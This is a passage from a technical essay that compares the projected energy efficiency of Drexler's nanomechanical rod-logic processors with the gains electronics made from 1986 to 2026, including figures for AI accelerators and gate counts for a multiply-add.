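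The sharpest dispute about Drexler's own design concerns the link between friction and jitter. Critics say that Drexler calculated how heat makes the rods vibrate internally, but not how it pushes them back and forth along their tracks. They put his friction figure into the fluctuation-dissipation relation and find that a rod could wander by about 0.7 nanometres during a cycle, which is roughly the displacement that would cause a gate error.

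Defenders answer that the rods are not free to wander like that, because a spring drives each one and knobs pressing against the channel walls limit its travel. A simple calculation supports them, at least for a rod at the end of its stroke. Moving a rod a distance x against a restraint of stiffness s takes ½sx² of energy, so a stiffness of only about 1.7 newtons per metre is enough to make a 0.7-nanometre slip require 100 kT. A carbon-carbon bond has a stiffness of roughly 430 newtons per metre. The hinge in the link design has a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre, which would hold its thermal jitter to about 0.02 nanometres.

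At least one critic has accepted that the 0.7-nanometre figure does not apply if the restraints work as Drexler described. The remaining objection, about energy, is harder to dismiss. Drexler's friction figure is about as low as a flawless block of diamond could achieve at that frequency, even without rubbing or the radiation of sound. Such a block would still lose energy through Akhiezer damping, which occurs because any strain disturbs the crystal's thermal vibrations. The critics estimate that separate rods that slide and collide would lose 100 to 1,000 times more. They also find it suspicious that the force noise implied by Drexler's drag is within a few times of the minimum set by quantum mechanics, since the parts are made of thousands of atoms and operate at room temperature.

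Defenders can reply that a designer could make the rods larger or run them more slowly. The critics concede that a large and slow enough version would work, but they doubt that it would still outperform a transistor.

The simulation of the bonded rotor shows that very low friction is plausible for some molecular joints, but the rotor has no sliding surfaces. The simulated nested nanotubes do slide against each other, and their friction was about 100 times higher. Neither simulation models Drexler's rods, so the comparison only suggests that a 100-fold penalty is believable.

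The critics' figures would make the benchmark processor much less efficient. If every gate loses 100 times as much energy and the rest of the budget stays the same, the processor draws about 1.3 microwatts instead of 60 nanowatts and performs 7 × 10^14 operations per joule. If the gates lose 1,000 times as much, it performs about 8 × 10^13. Each gate would then lose about 3 kT per cycle, more than it would by erasing a bit, and computing reversibly would no longer save much energy at that speed.

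### Gates that work among thermal collisions

Seet and colleagues tried to avoid the kinetic-energy problem by making the moving parts so small and light that they carry little more kinetic energy than thermal motion gives them. Even at 2.87 gigahertz, a gate and the parts that drive it had at most 0.3 kT of extra kinetic energy. Such parts cannot coast into position, so the mechanism has to hold them in place at every step.

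Their model is made of rigid clusters of beads, which have realistic sizes and masses but do not represent any particular molecule. Springs connect the clusters, random forces imitate thermal collisions, and the drag is set to that of air. A rotating field acts as the clock by pulling on an arrow-like element in each gate.

They first checked that the model obeys Landauer's principle. As the clock slowed, the work needed to overwrite a bit approached kT ln 2, at both 298 and 596 kelvin. Running the process backwards returned the same amount of work and left the bit random.

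The next test was of a single NAND gate, in which a pair of swivelling wings connects two inputs to one output. The gate keeps its inputs, so the operation loses no information. For every combination of inputs, the work it dissipated fell in proportion to clock speed, trending towards zero as it should in a reversible gate. The gate made no errors in 120,000 runs at 1.44 gigahertz, even at four times room temperature.

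Seet and colleagues ran into trouble when they connected the output of one gate directly to the input of the next. At room temperature, a chain of two gates gives the wrong answer 4.6 percent of the time, and a chain of three 12.9 percent. They suggest two causes. First, slightly flexible parts in series act like springs joined end to end, so a longer chain is softer and transmits a weaker push. Second, the parts that strengthen each gate's output all acted at the same moment, sometimes before the signal had arrived, which could lock in a wrong value.

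The fix was to strengthen the gates one after another, and to disconnect each gate from the next until its own output had settled. Chains of four gates then ran 60,000 times without an error at up to three times room temperature. With a few extra strengthening stages, a three-gate circuit that adds two bits made no errors in 4,800 runs at 596 kelvin, and its dissipation again fell towards zero as the clock slowed. The two rounds of extra stages slowed the circuit by 20 and 17 percent respectively. The fix also needs a separately timed drive for each level of gates, and each drive has to pause instead of turning steadily.

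These runs are too few to show that a processor would be reliable. A processor with a million gates running at a gigahertz performs 10^15 gate operations per second. In the worst case that Seet and colleagues tested, a single NAND gate switching between two sets of inputs failed once in 2,000 runs at four times room temperature. If errors follow the usual e^(-E/kT) rule, that implies about 6 × 10^-14 errors per operation at room temperature, or about 60 errors a second across the processor. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because the same rule predicts two or three errors in 60,000 runs at three times room temperature, and there were none. Still, a designer would want a stiffer gate or some error correction, and either would take energy or space.

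The model shows that a gate can work when its parts have no more energy than the thermal motion around them, provided that something holds them in position. But it does not settle the friction dispute either, because it represents most of the losses as air drag and treats the parts as rigid. Rigid parts cannot absorb energy in their own vibrations, which critics expect to be the source of much of the heat.

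### The energy of control

In 2016 Miquel López-Suárez, Igor Neri and Luca Gammaitoni reported a real mechanical gate that dissipated less than kT. The gate was a cantilever, visible under a microscope, that computed the OR of two inputs by bending towards charged electrodes. They measured the energy lost to friction in the cantilever as it moved.

Kish (2016), in *Comments on "Sub-kBT Micro-Electromechanical Irreversible Logic Gate"*, accepted the friction measurement but objected that it left out the largest loss. Charging the electrode to set the input and discharging it afterwards each turn ½CV² into heat, as in a CMOS gate. The signal must be large enough to withstand thermal noise, so Kish puts the minimum loss at 70 to 100 kT.

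Kish also anticipated the objection that a coil could recover the charge, as in switching power supplies. The coil needs two more switches, and at this scale each would use about as much energy as the coil saves.

This is a convincing criticism of the experiment. The energy of a moving part is not the energy of a gate if an outside supply uses much more energy to set the inputs. Kish also applies the 70 to 100 kT to any system with thermally activated errors, which is less secure because a machine may be able to recover part of the signal energy. The argument about extra switches depends on every gate needing its own. In rod logic, and in the gates of Seet and colleagues, one drive can serve many gates, which share its losses. Timing each level of gates separately multiplies the number of drives by the depth of the circuit, but not by the number of gates.

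The shared drive still uses some energy. In *Dissipation Bound for Thermodynamic Control*, Machta (2015) derived a minimum dissipation for the control itself, which idealised treatments of slow, reversible driving set to zero. Seet and colleagues likewise left the energy of their rotating field out of the totals, arguing that it becomes negligible per gate when the field drives enough gates. That is reasonable for a large machine, but nobody has shown how small the drive's energy per gate becomes for a complete molecular processor with its clock.

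A second cantilever experiment measured the heat produced by erasing a bit. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, used a strip 200 micrometres long with a magnet on its tip. A facing magnet gave the strip two stable positions, for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they moved the facing magnet away, pulled the strip to one side with an electrode, and then brought the magnet back. Over 800 repetitions, the heat came to less than twice the Landauer bound.

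That was the bound for an effective temperature of 50 million kelvin. The strip's internal friction would have hidden the effect at room temperature, so the experimenters shook the strip with random noise to imitate extreme heat. The bound for the shaken strip was about 5 × 10^-16 joules, which is 180,000 times the bound at room temperature and more than ten times the energy of the smallest logic signals of 2005. Some slower or lopsided erasures released less heat than the bound, but only because they often failed. When the procedure took more than a second, it succeeded less than 75 percent of the time. The experiment confirms that the theory applies to a mechanical bit, but at energies far above those in the nanomechanical projections.

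### What exists in 2026

By 2002 engineers had built and tested micrometre-scale mechanical NAND gates and memory cells. Merkle and colleagues calculate that a standard process with two-micrometre features could fit the mechanical equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as the Intel 4004 had, on a die 2.8 centimetres square.

Molecular versions have been designed but not built. Chemists have made molecules with rotating and sliding joints, but Hogg and colleagues say that large-scale manufacturing with atomic precision is an unsolved problem. Seet and colleagues say that chemical synthesis cannot yet produce their gates efficiently. In *Open notebook*, an undated online plan for a rod-logic demonstration, Kakama proposes to build a gate that matches a 3-nanometre chip process in either size or switching energy, but reports no device.

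The original group's most detailed recent design is electronic. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025), by Merkle, Freitas and Damian Allis, describes a transistor of 7,694 atoms. The transistor occupies 46.5 cubic nanometres, about three times the volume of one of Drexler's rod-logic gates, and like those gates it exists only as a design. The move to electronics fits Freitas's earlier view that electronics might outperform rods.

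In the web notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), an early enthusiast for *Engines of Creation* concludes that molecular technology has advanced but not along Drexler's lines, and that even people inspired by the book went on to work on systems that are wetter, more random and more like chemistry. This is evidence about which path turned out to be practical. A rigid molecular machine could still be possible but very hard to build.

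### A range for the comparison

The table converts the main cases into instructions per joule. Each case assumes a million gate or lock operations per instruction, as in the benchmark, except for Merkle's suggestion, which did not include a design.

| Case | Instructions per joule |
|---|---|
| Benchmark with gate losses 1,000 times higher | 8 × 10^13 |
| Benchmark with gate losses 100 times higher | 7 × 10^14 |
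| Benchmark as designed | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Link locks at 100 megahertz with a Q of 10,000, no bits erased | 9 × 10^16 |
| Merkle's suggestion, slower and nearly reversible | At least 10^18 |
| Link locks at 100 megahertz, joint friction only | 4 × 10^19 |

A fair range for a nanomechanical processor is 10^14 to 10^18 instructions per joule, with Drexler's 10^16 in the middle. Reaching the top of the range requires a slow clock (about 30 megahertz or less if energy recovery is as good as in the best cantilevers) and a processor that erases no more than a few hundred bits per instruction. Higher figures, including 10^21 FLOP per joule, include little besides friction in the joints. The range is wide because of the two largest unknowns. Sliding contacts may lose 100 to 1,000 times more energy than Drexler calculated, while slower and more fully reversible operation could cut energy use by a factor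 of 100. The range also assumes that someone can build the machine and that it would work, which no experiment has yet shown.

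## How much more efficient electronics became, 1986 to 2026

Two processors from around the time of *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems* provide a starting point. Intel's 386, released in 1985, executed about 5 million instructions per second at 16 megahertz on roughly 2 watts, or 2.5 × 10^6 instructions per joule. Digital Equipment's Alpha 21064 of 1992 was one of the fastest microprocessors of its day. At 200 megahertz it could start two instructions per cycle, so its peak was 400 million instructions per second on about 30 watts, or 1.3 × 10^7 instructions per joule. One instruction in each pair could be a 64-bit floating-point operation, which gives a peak of 200 million FLOP per second, or 6.7 × 10^6 FLOP per joule.

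The Alpha is a better baseline than the 386 for AI chips, because makers rate those chips in FLOPs and the 386 needed a separate coprocessor for floating-point arithmetic. Both figures cover only the processor. A 1980s desktop computer drew about 100 watts, most of it outside the processor, so the whole machine was tens of times less efficient than the processor alone.

### Koomey's law

In 2011, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues published the standard long-run measurement of computing efficiency. They found that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years since the first electronic computers, a trend known as Koomey's law. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD wrote in Electronic Design's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016) that efficiency rose by ten orders of magnitude between the mid-1940s and 2000. Koomey's law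 describes peak efficiency, the efficiency of a computer running at full speed.

The original study did not look closely at the years after 2000. Koomey reanalysed the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. AMD's figures for its own products from 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on this slower trend. Over a decade, efficiency rises about 76-fold at the older rate and about 14-fold at the newer one.

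The result is similar for supercomputers. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that from 2008 to 2023, the best efficiency of high-performance machines doubled every 2.29 years, while their performance doubled every 1.85 years. Over those 15 years, efficiency grew about 94-fold and performance about 276-fold, so the fastest machines got some of their speed by drawing about three times as much power.

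Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, a method named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard in which a transistor's dimensions and supply voltage are reduced by the same factor. Halving the dimensions roughly halves the capacitance C, and halving the voltage V cuts V² to a quarter, so the switching energy, ½CV², falls to about an eighth. Smaller transistors also switch faster. Koomey said in MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) that the changes that improve a computer's performance, such as smaller components and lower capacitance, also improve its efficiency. For decades, each new generation of chips was both faster and more efficient.

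The method stopped working because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold each time engineers lower its threshold voltage (the voltage at which it turns on) by somewhat less than a tenth of a volt. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt in the early 2000s, and have fallen only slightly since. At a fixed voltage, halving a transistor's dimensions only halves its switching energy.

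At Koomey's two rates, efficiency would have risen about 430-fold from 1986 to 2000 and about 1,000-fold from 2000 to 2026, or 5.6 orders of magnitude in total. If the older rate had continued, the total would have been 7.5 orders of magnitude, a gain nearly 80 times as large.

Computers typically run at their peak only 1 to 2 percent of the time, according to Electronic Design. Koomey and Naffziger found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016, because chips got better at saving power when idle. These savings benefit laptops, but efficiency in typical use is a poor measure of how much energy a computation takes. AI accelerators also spend far more of their time working, so peak efficiency is more relevant for them.

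### AI accelerators at 16, 8 and 4 bits

*Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. That is about 200,000 times the Alpha's figure, though the Alpha's figure is for 64-bit numbers.

Makers of newer accelerators quote a separate speed for each precision, and some of their highest figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero but the quoted speed still includes them. NVIDIA advertises 50 petaflops (5 × 10^16 FLOPs per second) at 4 bits for its Rubin GPU, but the figure without sparsity is 35 petaflops. All the figures below are without sparsity.

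Rubin is rated at 4 petaflops at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. NVIDIA's specifications don't include the chip's power. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weaker source, puts it at 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts depending on the setting. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of the chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. That implies 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits for the whole site. This figure may be somewhat generous because it assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed. Also, if every chip drew 2.3 kilowatts, only 200 watts per chip would be left for other processors, memory, networking and cooling.

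HMC-Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* lists AMD's previous accelerator, the MI355X, at 1,400 watts, with speeds of 2.52, 5.03 and 10.07 petaflops at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Its successor, the MI455X, came out in July 2026. AMD gives its speeds at the same precisions as 5, 20.1 and 40.3 petaflops but does not list its power. At 16 bits it is about twice as fast as the MI355X, so it is more efficient only if it draws less than about 2,800 watts. At 8 and 4 bits it is four times as fast and almost certainly more efficient.

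Google sells time on its own accelerators, called TPUs. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Ironwood, the seventh generation, as generally available in groups of 9,216 chips with a combined 42.5 exaflops, or 4.6 petaflops per chip. Lynskey, in *Google TPUs Series*, gives the same figure for 8-bit numbers and half as much for 16-bit ones. Lynskey puts the chip's power at about 600 watts, but XPU.pub reports that it needs about as much as Nvidia's Blackwell (the generation before Rubin), which draws roughly 1,000 watts. The table includes both estimates.

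| Chip | Assumed power | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit FLOP per joule | 4-bit FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | – | – |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 7.2 × 10^12 |
| Google Ironwood | 600 to 1,000 W | 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^12 | 4.6 to 7.7 × 10^12 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,800 to 2,300 W | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12 | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 |
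| Nvidia Rubin, whole site | 2,500 W per chip | 1.6 × 10^12 | 7.0 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

Google's newer training chip, the TPU 8t, reaches 121 exaflops at 4 bits in a group of 9,600 chips, according to ServeTheHome, and delivers about twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If that comparison uses each chip's lowest precision, the TPU 8t's efficiency is roughly 10^13 4-bit FLOP per joule, close to Rubin's.

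Efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic has improved slowly. Rubin is 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which came out four years earlier. On Koomey's slower trend, it would be almost three times as efficient. Nvidia and AMD have put most of their effort into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, where the gains are much larger.

A 4-bit FLOP is also less precise than a 16-bit one. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so chips group numbers into small blocks that share a scale factor to cover a useful range. Even so, ServeTheHome notes that not every part of an AI model can run at 4 bits, so a chip's 4-bit rating is best read as the upper end of what it can do on AI work.

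### 64-bit work and the Green500

Scientific computing offers a fairer comparison with the Alpha, because much of it still uses 64-bit numbers. The Green500 ranks supercomputers by their measured efficiency on HPL, a standard benchmark that solves a very large set of linear equations. The measurement covers the whole computer, though HPL suits the hardware unusually well.

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, as the leader in June 2026, with 73.28 gigaflops per watt, or 7.3 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. KAIROS is small for a supercomputer and drew about 42 kilowatts during the test. The second and third systems are larger versions of the same design, and TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) lists them at 70.91 and 69.43 gigaflops per watt. Efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows.

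All three use Nvidia's GH200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100. Newer accelerators would have difficulty replacing it at the top because their makers have cut back on 64-bit circuits. Rubin is rated at 33 teraflops at 64 bits. At the power settings above, that is at most about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, a quarter of what KAIROS achieves as a whole system. AMD reduced 64-bit performance from 78.6 teraflops in the MI355X to 5 in the MI455X.

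Chips designed for scientific work can be more efficient. The fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 list, China's LineShine, uses the LX2 processor. According to *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026), the LX2 delivers 60.3 teraflops at 64 bits for 690 watts, or 8.7 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. Like the Alpha's figure, this is a peak rate for the chip alone. It is 13,000 times the Alpha's, a gain of 4.1 orders of magnitude in 34 years at the same precision. Koomey's two rates imply a gain of 4.5 orders over the same period.

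### Peak ratings and real AI work

An accelerator reaches its peak speed only when all its arithmetic circuits are busy in every cycle. In practice, they are often idle until data arrives. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a large number of the model's parameters from memory. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for all of the users.

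SemiAnalysis' *TPU InferenceX Full Steam* reports a measured rate of 9,364 tokens per second per Ironwood chip when each user receives 20 tokens per second. This speed allows a rough estimate of energy efficiency. A language model performs about 2 FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, the chip would do 7.5 × 10^14 useful FLOPs per second, which is 16 percent of its 8-bit peak. At 600 to 1,000 watts, the chip would do 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule and use about a tenth of a joule per token. If the model used fewer parameters, the chip would be running further below its peak.

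Training gets closer to the peak because the chip can process many tokens together. Large training runs commonly achieve around 40 percent of the 16-bit rating, which would give the 100-megawatt Rubin site about 6 × 10^11 useful 16-bit FLOP per joule. A reasonable figure for real AI work in 2026 is therefore around 10^12 FLOP per joule, less than a tenth of the best 4-bit rating.

### Where the gain came from

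Nobody publishes the energy per switch or the number of switches per operation for a whole chip, but substitutes can be calculated. Multiplying the transistor count by the clock rate gives transistor-cycles per second. Dividing the chip's power by this rate gives the average energy per transistor per cycle, and dividing the rate by the chip's speed in FLOPS gives the transistor-cycles per FLOP.

The Alpha had 1.68 million transistors. At 200 megahertz and 30 watts, it used 8.9 × 10^-14 joules per transistor per cycle, and each 64-bit FLOP took 1.7 million transistor-cycles. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors and a peak clock rate of 2.4 gigahertz. If it draws 2 kilowatts, which is in the same range as Rubin, it uses 2.6 × 10^-18 joules per transistor per cycle. A 25 percent error in the power estimate would change the result by only a tenth of an order of magnitude.

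AMD's ratings also show the effects of specialised circuits and lower precision separately. The MI455X has general-purpose vector circuits, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, and matrix circuits, which only multiply blocks of numbers and add up the results. At 16 bits, the vector circuits reach 0.315 petaflops and the matrix circuits reach 5 petaflops, 16 times as much. Going from 16 to 4 bits makes the matrix circuits another 8 times faster.

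| Source of the gain, Alpha to MI455X | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Less energy per transistor per cycle | 34,000 | 4.5 |
| Matrix circuits instead of vector circuits | 16 | 1.2 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 8 | 0.9 |
| More transistor-cycles per vector FLOP | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Total | 3 million | 6.5 |

The last loss arises partly because the vector circuits of the MI455X are no faster at 16 bits than at 32, although a 16-bit FLOP should take far fewer transistors than a 64-bit one. The chip's transistor count also includes a large amount of memory, networking hardware and matrix circuits, even when only the vector circuits are working.

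Matrix circuits save energy mainly by spreading the overhead of handling instructions and fetching data over more arithmetic. Multiplying two n-by-n blocks of numbers takes about 2n³ FLOPs but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip performs about n FLOPs for each number it fetches. With 16-by-16 blocks, it can perform 8,192 FLOPs on 512 numbers with a single instruction. A general-purpose processor like the Alpha had to fetch and decode an instruction for every FLOP.

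Lower precision saves less energy than theory suggests. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the precision, so 4-bit arithmetic would use one-sixteenth as much energy as 16-bit. In practice, 4-bit arithmetic is 4 times as fast as 16-bit on the MI355X, 8 times as fast on the MI455X and almost 9 times as fast on Rubin. Moving the numbers also takes energy, which falls only in proportion to their length.

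This division is approximate. The factor of 34,000 probably overstates the improvement in the transistors, because more of a modern chip's transistors are in memory cells or idle circuits at any moment, which lowers the average. The factor of 16 compares speeds, and equals the energy saving only if the chip draws the same power in both modes. It probably draws less when the matrix circuits are idle, so the real saving is probably smaller.

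Evidence from other chips also suggests that design can matter as much as manufacturing. In *Energy Estimates Across Layers of Computing*, Shankar (2023) compared twelve processors from 2012 to 2022 at several precisions. In some cases, a chip made with older technology used less energy per operation than a differently designed chip made with newer technology.

The long-run record provides a loose check. Ho and colleagues estimate that modern microprocessors are roughly a quadrillion times, or 15 orders of magnitude, more efficient than ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946. Koomey's trend accounts for ten of those orders by 2000 and about 2.5 more by the H100's release in 2022. Matrix circuits (1.2 orders) and the switch from 64-bit to 16-bit multiplication (about 1.4 orders, based on gate counts for a simple multiplier) would roughly account for the other 2.5. AI accelerators have therefore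 improved faster than Koomey's slower trend largely by doing simpler work.

From 1986 to the Alpha, efficiency rose by about 0.7 orders of magnitude if measured by the instructions per joule of the 386 and the Alpha, or 1.1 orders at Koomey's rate. Adding this to the gain since the Alpha gives a total gain in peak efficiency from 1986 to 2026 of about five orders of magnitude at 64 bits and a little over seven for 4-bit matrix arithmetic.

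### What the nanotechnology writers expected of silicon

*Unbounding the Future*, a popular 1991 book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, quotes John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, who thought that electronics might be less than ten years from "hitting the wall" in shrinking components further. It also quotes Federico Capasso of Bell Labs, who said that some people expected difficulties at 150 nanometres and others later.

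Walker was partly right. Dennard scaling ended around 2000, about when Walker expected trouble, and efficiency has grown more slowly since. But transistors kept shrinking. Chipmakers went below 150 nanometres in the early 2000s, and AMD makes the MI455X with processes called 2 and 3 nanometres. Those names refer to generations of technology, not measured sizes, but the transistors are far smaller than 150 nanometres.

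Walker's remark was part of an economic argument that if silicon was about to stall, companies would have a reason to pay for molecular electronics. Walker expected molecular electronics to be a thousand times faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient than the chips of 1991. On Koomey's trend, silicon achieved a thousandfold gain in efficiency by about 2011 without any molecular engineering. Molecular devices might still be much better than today's chips, but the industry could keep improving without them, which removed much of the commercial pressure the book relied on.

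In *Reversible electronic logic using switches*, Merkle (1993) extrapolated the trends of the time and concluded that the limit of kT ln 2 per logic operation would become significant in one to two decades (2003 to 2013). Further progress would then require reversible logic, and Merkle described two ways to build it from electronic switches.

That forecast was too early. Near the start of Merkle's window, Frank (2004) estimated in *Reversible Computing* that the Landauer bound was still about 10,000 times below the switching energy of the day. Frank expected conventional chips to reach the bound in another 15 to 30 years, and to reach 100 kT, the signal energy needed for reliable logic, in 8 to 15 years. The latest date for 100 kT, 2019, has also passed, and the MI455X still uses about 630 kT per transistor per cycle on the figures above, or 900 times the Landauer bound. Most transistors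 do not switch in every cycle, so the average energy of an actual switch, including the wires it drives, must be higher.

Shankar lists a much lower figure for switching a transistor, 2.87 × 10^-19 joules, or about 70 kT. This is exactly 100 times kT ln 2 at room temperature, which suggests that it is a theoretical allowance for reliable switching rather than a measurement of a real transistor. If real transistors did switch at this energy, chips would be close to the thermal limits.

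Whole computations are even further from the Landauer bound. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories estimate that a machine performing 10^21 floating-point operations per second would need more than 10 gigawatts with the technology of the time, but tens of kilowatts at the bound, a difference of five to six orders of magnitude. Merkle and Frank were right that the bound limits how efficient conventional logic can become. Both expected the energy per switch to keep falling at close to its historical rate, but the decline slowed when the voltage stopped falling.

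## The energy gap on a common measure

Drexler's benchmark processor uses 6 × 10^-17 joules per instruction, while the makers of AI accelerators rate their chips in FLOPs. Three reasonable ways to compare them are to treat an instruction as one FLOP, to compare single gates, or to calculate the energy each technology needs for the same arithmetic. Today's energy gap is four to seven orders of magnitude, depending on the method.

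All the chip figures below are peak rates. They include the power used by the memory beside the processor, whereas the benchmark's 60 nanowatts cover a processor with only 1,250 bytes of registers. This difference somewhat favours the rods in every comparison.

### One FLOP per instruction

The simplest method counts each benchmark instruction as one FLOP, as Freitas did in equating a billion operations per second with about a gigaflop.

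In 1992 the Alpha used 1.5 × 10^-7 joules per 64-bit FLOP, 2.5 billion times the benchmark's figure, or 9.4 orders of magnitude more. Whole computers were further behind. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) lists the 1997 supercomputer ASCI Red at 1.26 million FLOP per joule, about a fifth of the Alpha's efficiency.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit FLOP, which leaves a gap of 12,000 times, or 4.1 orders of magnitude. Rubin performs roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, or 5 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, which reduces the gap to about 8,000 times, or 3.9 orders. Google's Ironwood may be up to twice as efficient as Rubin, which would reduce the gap by up to another 0.3 orders.

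On this count, electronics has covered 5.5 of the original 9.4 orders of magnitude, or 58 percent. The share depends considerably on the arithmetic precision used. With Rubin's 4-bit rating, the remaining gap is about 3 orders and the share covered rises to 68 percent. With the LX2, which does 64-bit arithmetic as the Alpha did, the remaining gap is 5.3 orders and the share is 44 percent.

The comparison's weak point is its assumption that one instruction equals one FLOP. If the benchmark processor had no floating-point circuits and needed 30 instructions per FLOP, it would use 1.8 × 10^-15 joules per FLOP, and Rubin would be within a factor of 280 of it. That seems too pessimistic about the benchmark, because a designer could fit in a 64-bit multiply-add unit using about 35,000 of its million gates, or 3.5 percent.

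The accelerators raise a larger problem because their matrix circuits spread the overhead of each instruction over thousands of FLOPs, whereas the benchmark, like the Alpha, incurs that overhead on every operation.

### Gate against gate

Comparing single gates leaves out differences in how designers arrange them. The benchmark's 60 nanowatts, divided by a million gates and a billion cycles per second, is 6 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle. This figure includes each gate's share of the losses in the registers, clock and drive, so it is almost five times what the gate itself loses.

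The CMOS figure depends on how much of the surrounding circuit counts as part of the gate. Frank and Edwards put the energy of the smallest possible gate at about 1 femtojoule (10^-15 joules) in 1997 and 5 attojoules (5 × 10^-18 joules) in 2022. They estimate that a working gate uses 30 to 40 times as much energy because it has larger transistors and must also drive wires and other gates.

The rod-logic figure includes the moving rods that carry the signals, so the fair comparison is with a CMOS gate and its wires. Frank and Edwards calculate from the industry's roadmap that such a gate will use about 240 attojoules in 2037, half as much as in 2022. The 2022 figure is therefore about 490 attojoules, or 120,000 kT. Ho and colleagues give a range of 100 attojoules to 100 femtojoules for switching a CMOS gate, so 490 attojoules is towards the efficient end.

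Against 6 × 10^-23 joules, 490 attojoules is a gap of 8 million, or 6.9 orders.

The gap in 1992 has to be extrapolated from the 1997 process. The Alpha was made with features of about 0.75 microns, three times the size of those in the 1997 process, and ran at 3.3 volts instead of about 2.5. Capacitance falls roughly in proportion to size, so by the ½CV² rule a 1992 gate would have used about five times as much energy as one from 1997. Multiplying that by 35 to account for wires and other loads gives about 1.8 × 10^-13 joules. This is more likely too low than too high, since *Quantum Information Science from the Perspective of a Device and Materials Engineer*, written several years before 2007, puts the gates of its day at about 10^-13 joules per switching cycle.

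The 1992 gap was then about 3 billion, or 9.5 orders. Electronics has closed 2.6 of them, a share of only 27 percent.

That probably understates the progress, because the two technologies use energy differently when nothing changes. A CMOS gate uses little energy in a cycle in which its output stays the same, and Ho and colleagues take about 10 percent as a typical fraction of transistors that switch. The benchmark figure is an average over every gate in every cycle. Averaged the same way, a CMOS gate uses about 5 × 10^-17 joules per cycle, and the gap shrinks to 5.9 orders of magnitude.

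We can also average the energy over a whole chip, as we did for the benchmark. If we count four transistors per gate, the Alpha used 3.6 × 10^-13 joules per gate per cycle. AMD's MI455X uses about 10^-17, if it draws the 2 kilowatts assumed earlier. On this measure, the gap was 9.8 orders of magnitude in 1992 and is 5.2 now, so 46 percent of it has closed.

The chip-wide average errs in the other direction, because a modern chip's many idle transistors lower it. The Alpha also drove its gates unusually hard to reach 200 megahertz, which raised its starting figure. The true share for the gates is probably between 27 and 46 percent.

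### The same multiply-add on both machines

Neither method so far compares nanomechanical computers and real chips on the same task. The multiply-add is the natural choice. In this operation, a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two FLOPs and makes up most of the arithmetic that AI accelerators do.

We assume that the inputs are 16-bit floating-point numbers with 11 significant bits, and that the running total is a 32-bit floating-point number with 24. This arrangement is common because rounding errors would build up quickly in a 16-bit total.

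Published gate counts for the multiplication disagree. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) estimates about 584 gates at 16 bits, which is too low. Multiplying two 11-bit numbers produces 121 one-bit products, which the circuit must combine into a 22-bit answer. Circuits usually do this with full adders, which take in three bits and output two. Each adder removes one bit, so going from 121 bits to 22 takes 99 adders, but the paper's formula includes only 18.

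The multiplier needs about 1,190 NAND gates, counting nine for each of its 99 full adders plus those that form the one-bit products. The 8-bit multiplier in *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (2025) has 2,362 transistors. Scaling that count by the square of the number of bits gives about 4,500 transistors for 11 bits, equivalent to 1,100 NAND gates, which supports the estimate.

The addition takes even more gates than the multiplication. To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit has to shift one of them until their digits line up, add them, then shift the result back into standard form and round it. Van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) found in *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* that an 8-bit floating-point multiply-add with a 32-bit total needs 183 percent more gates than an 8-bit integer one.

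The table's estimate for the 16-bit case assumes that each two-way selector in a shifter uses four NAND gates and that the adders are simple ones that pass the carry one digit at a time.

| Part of the multiply-add | NAND gates |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the significant digits | 1,190 |
| Adding the exponents | 110 |
| Lining up the product with the running total | 800 |
| Adding or subtracting | 350 |
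| Restoring standard form and rounding | 880 |
| Total | about 3,300 |

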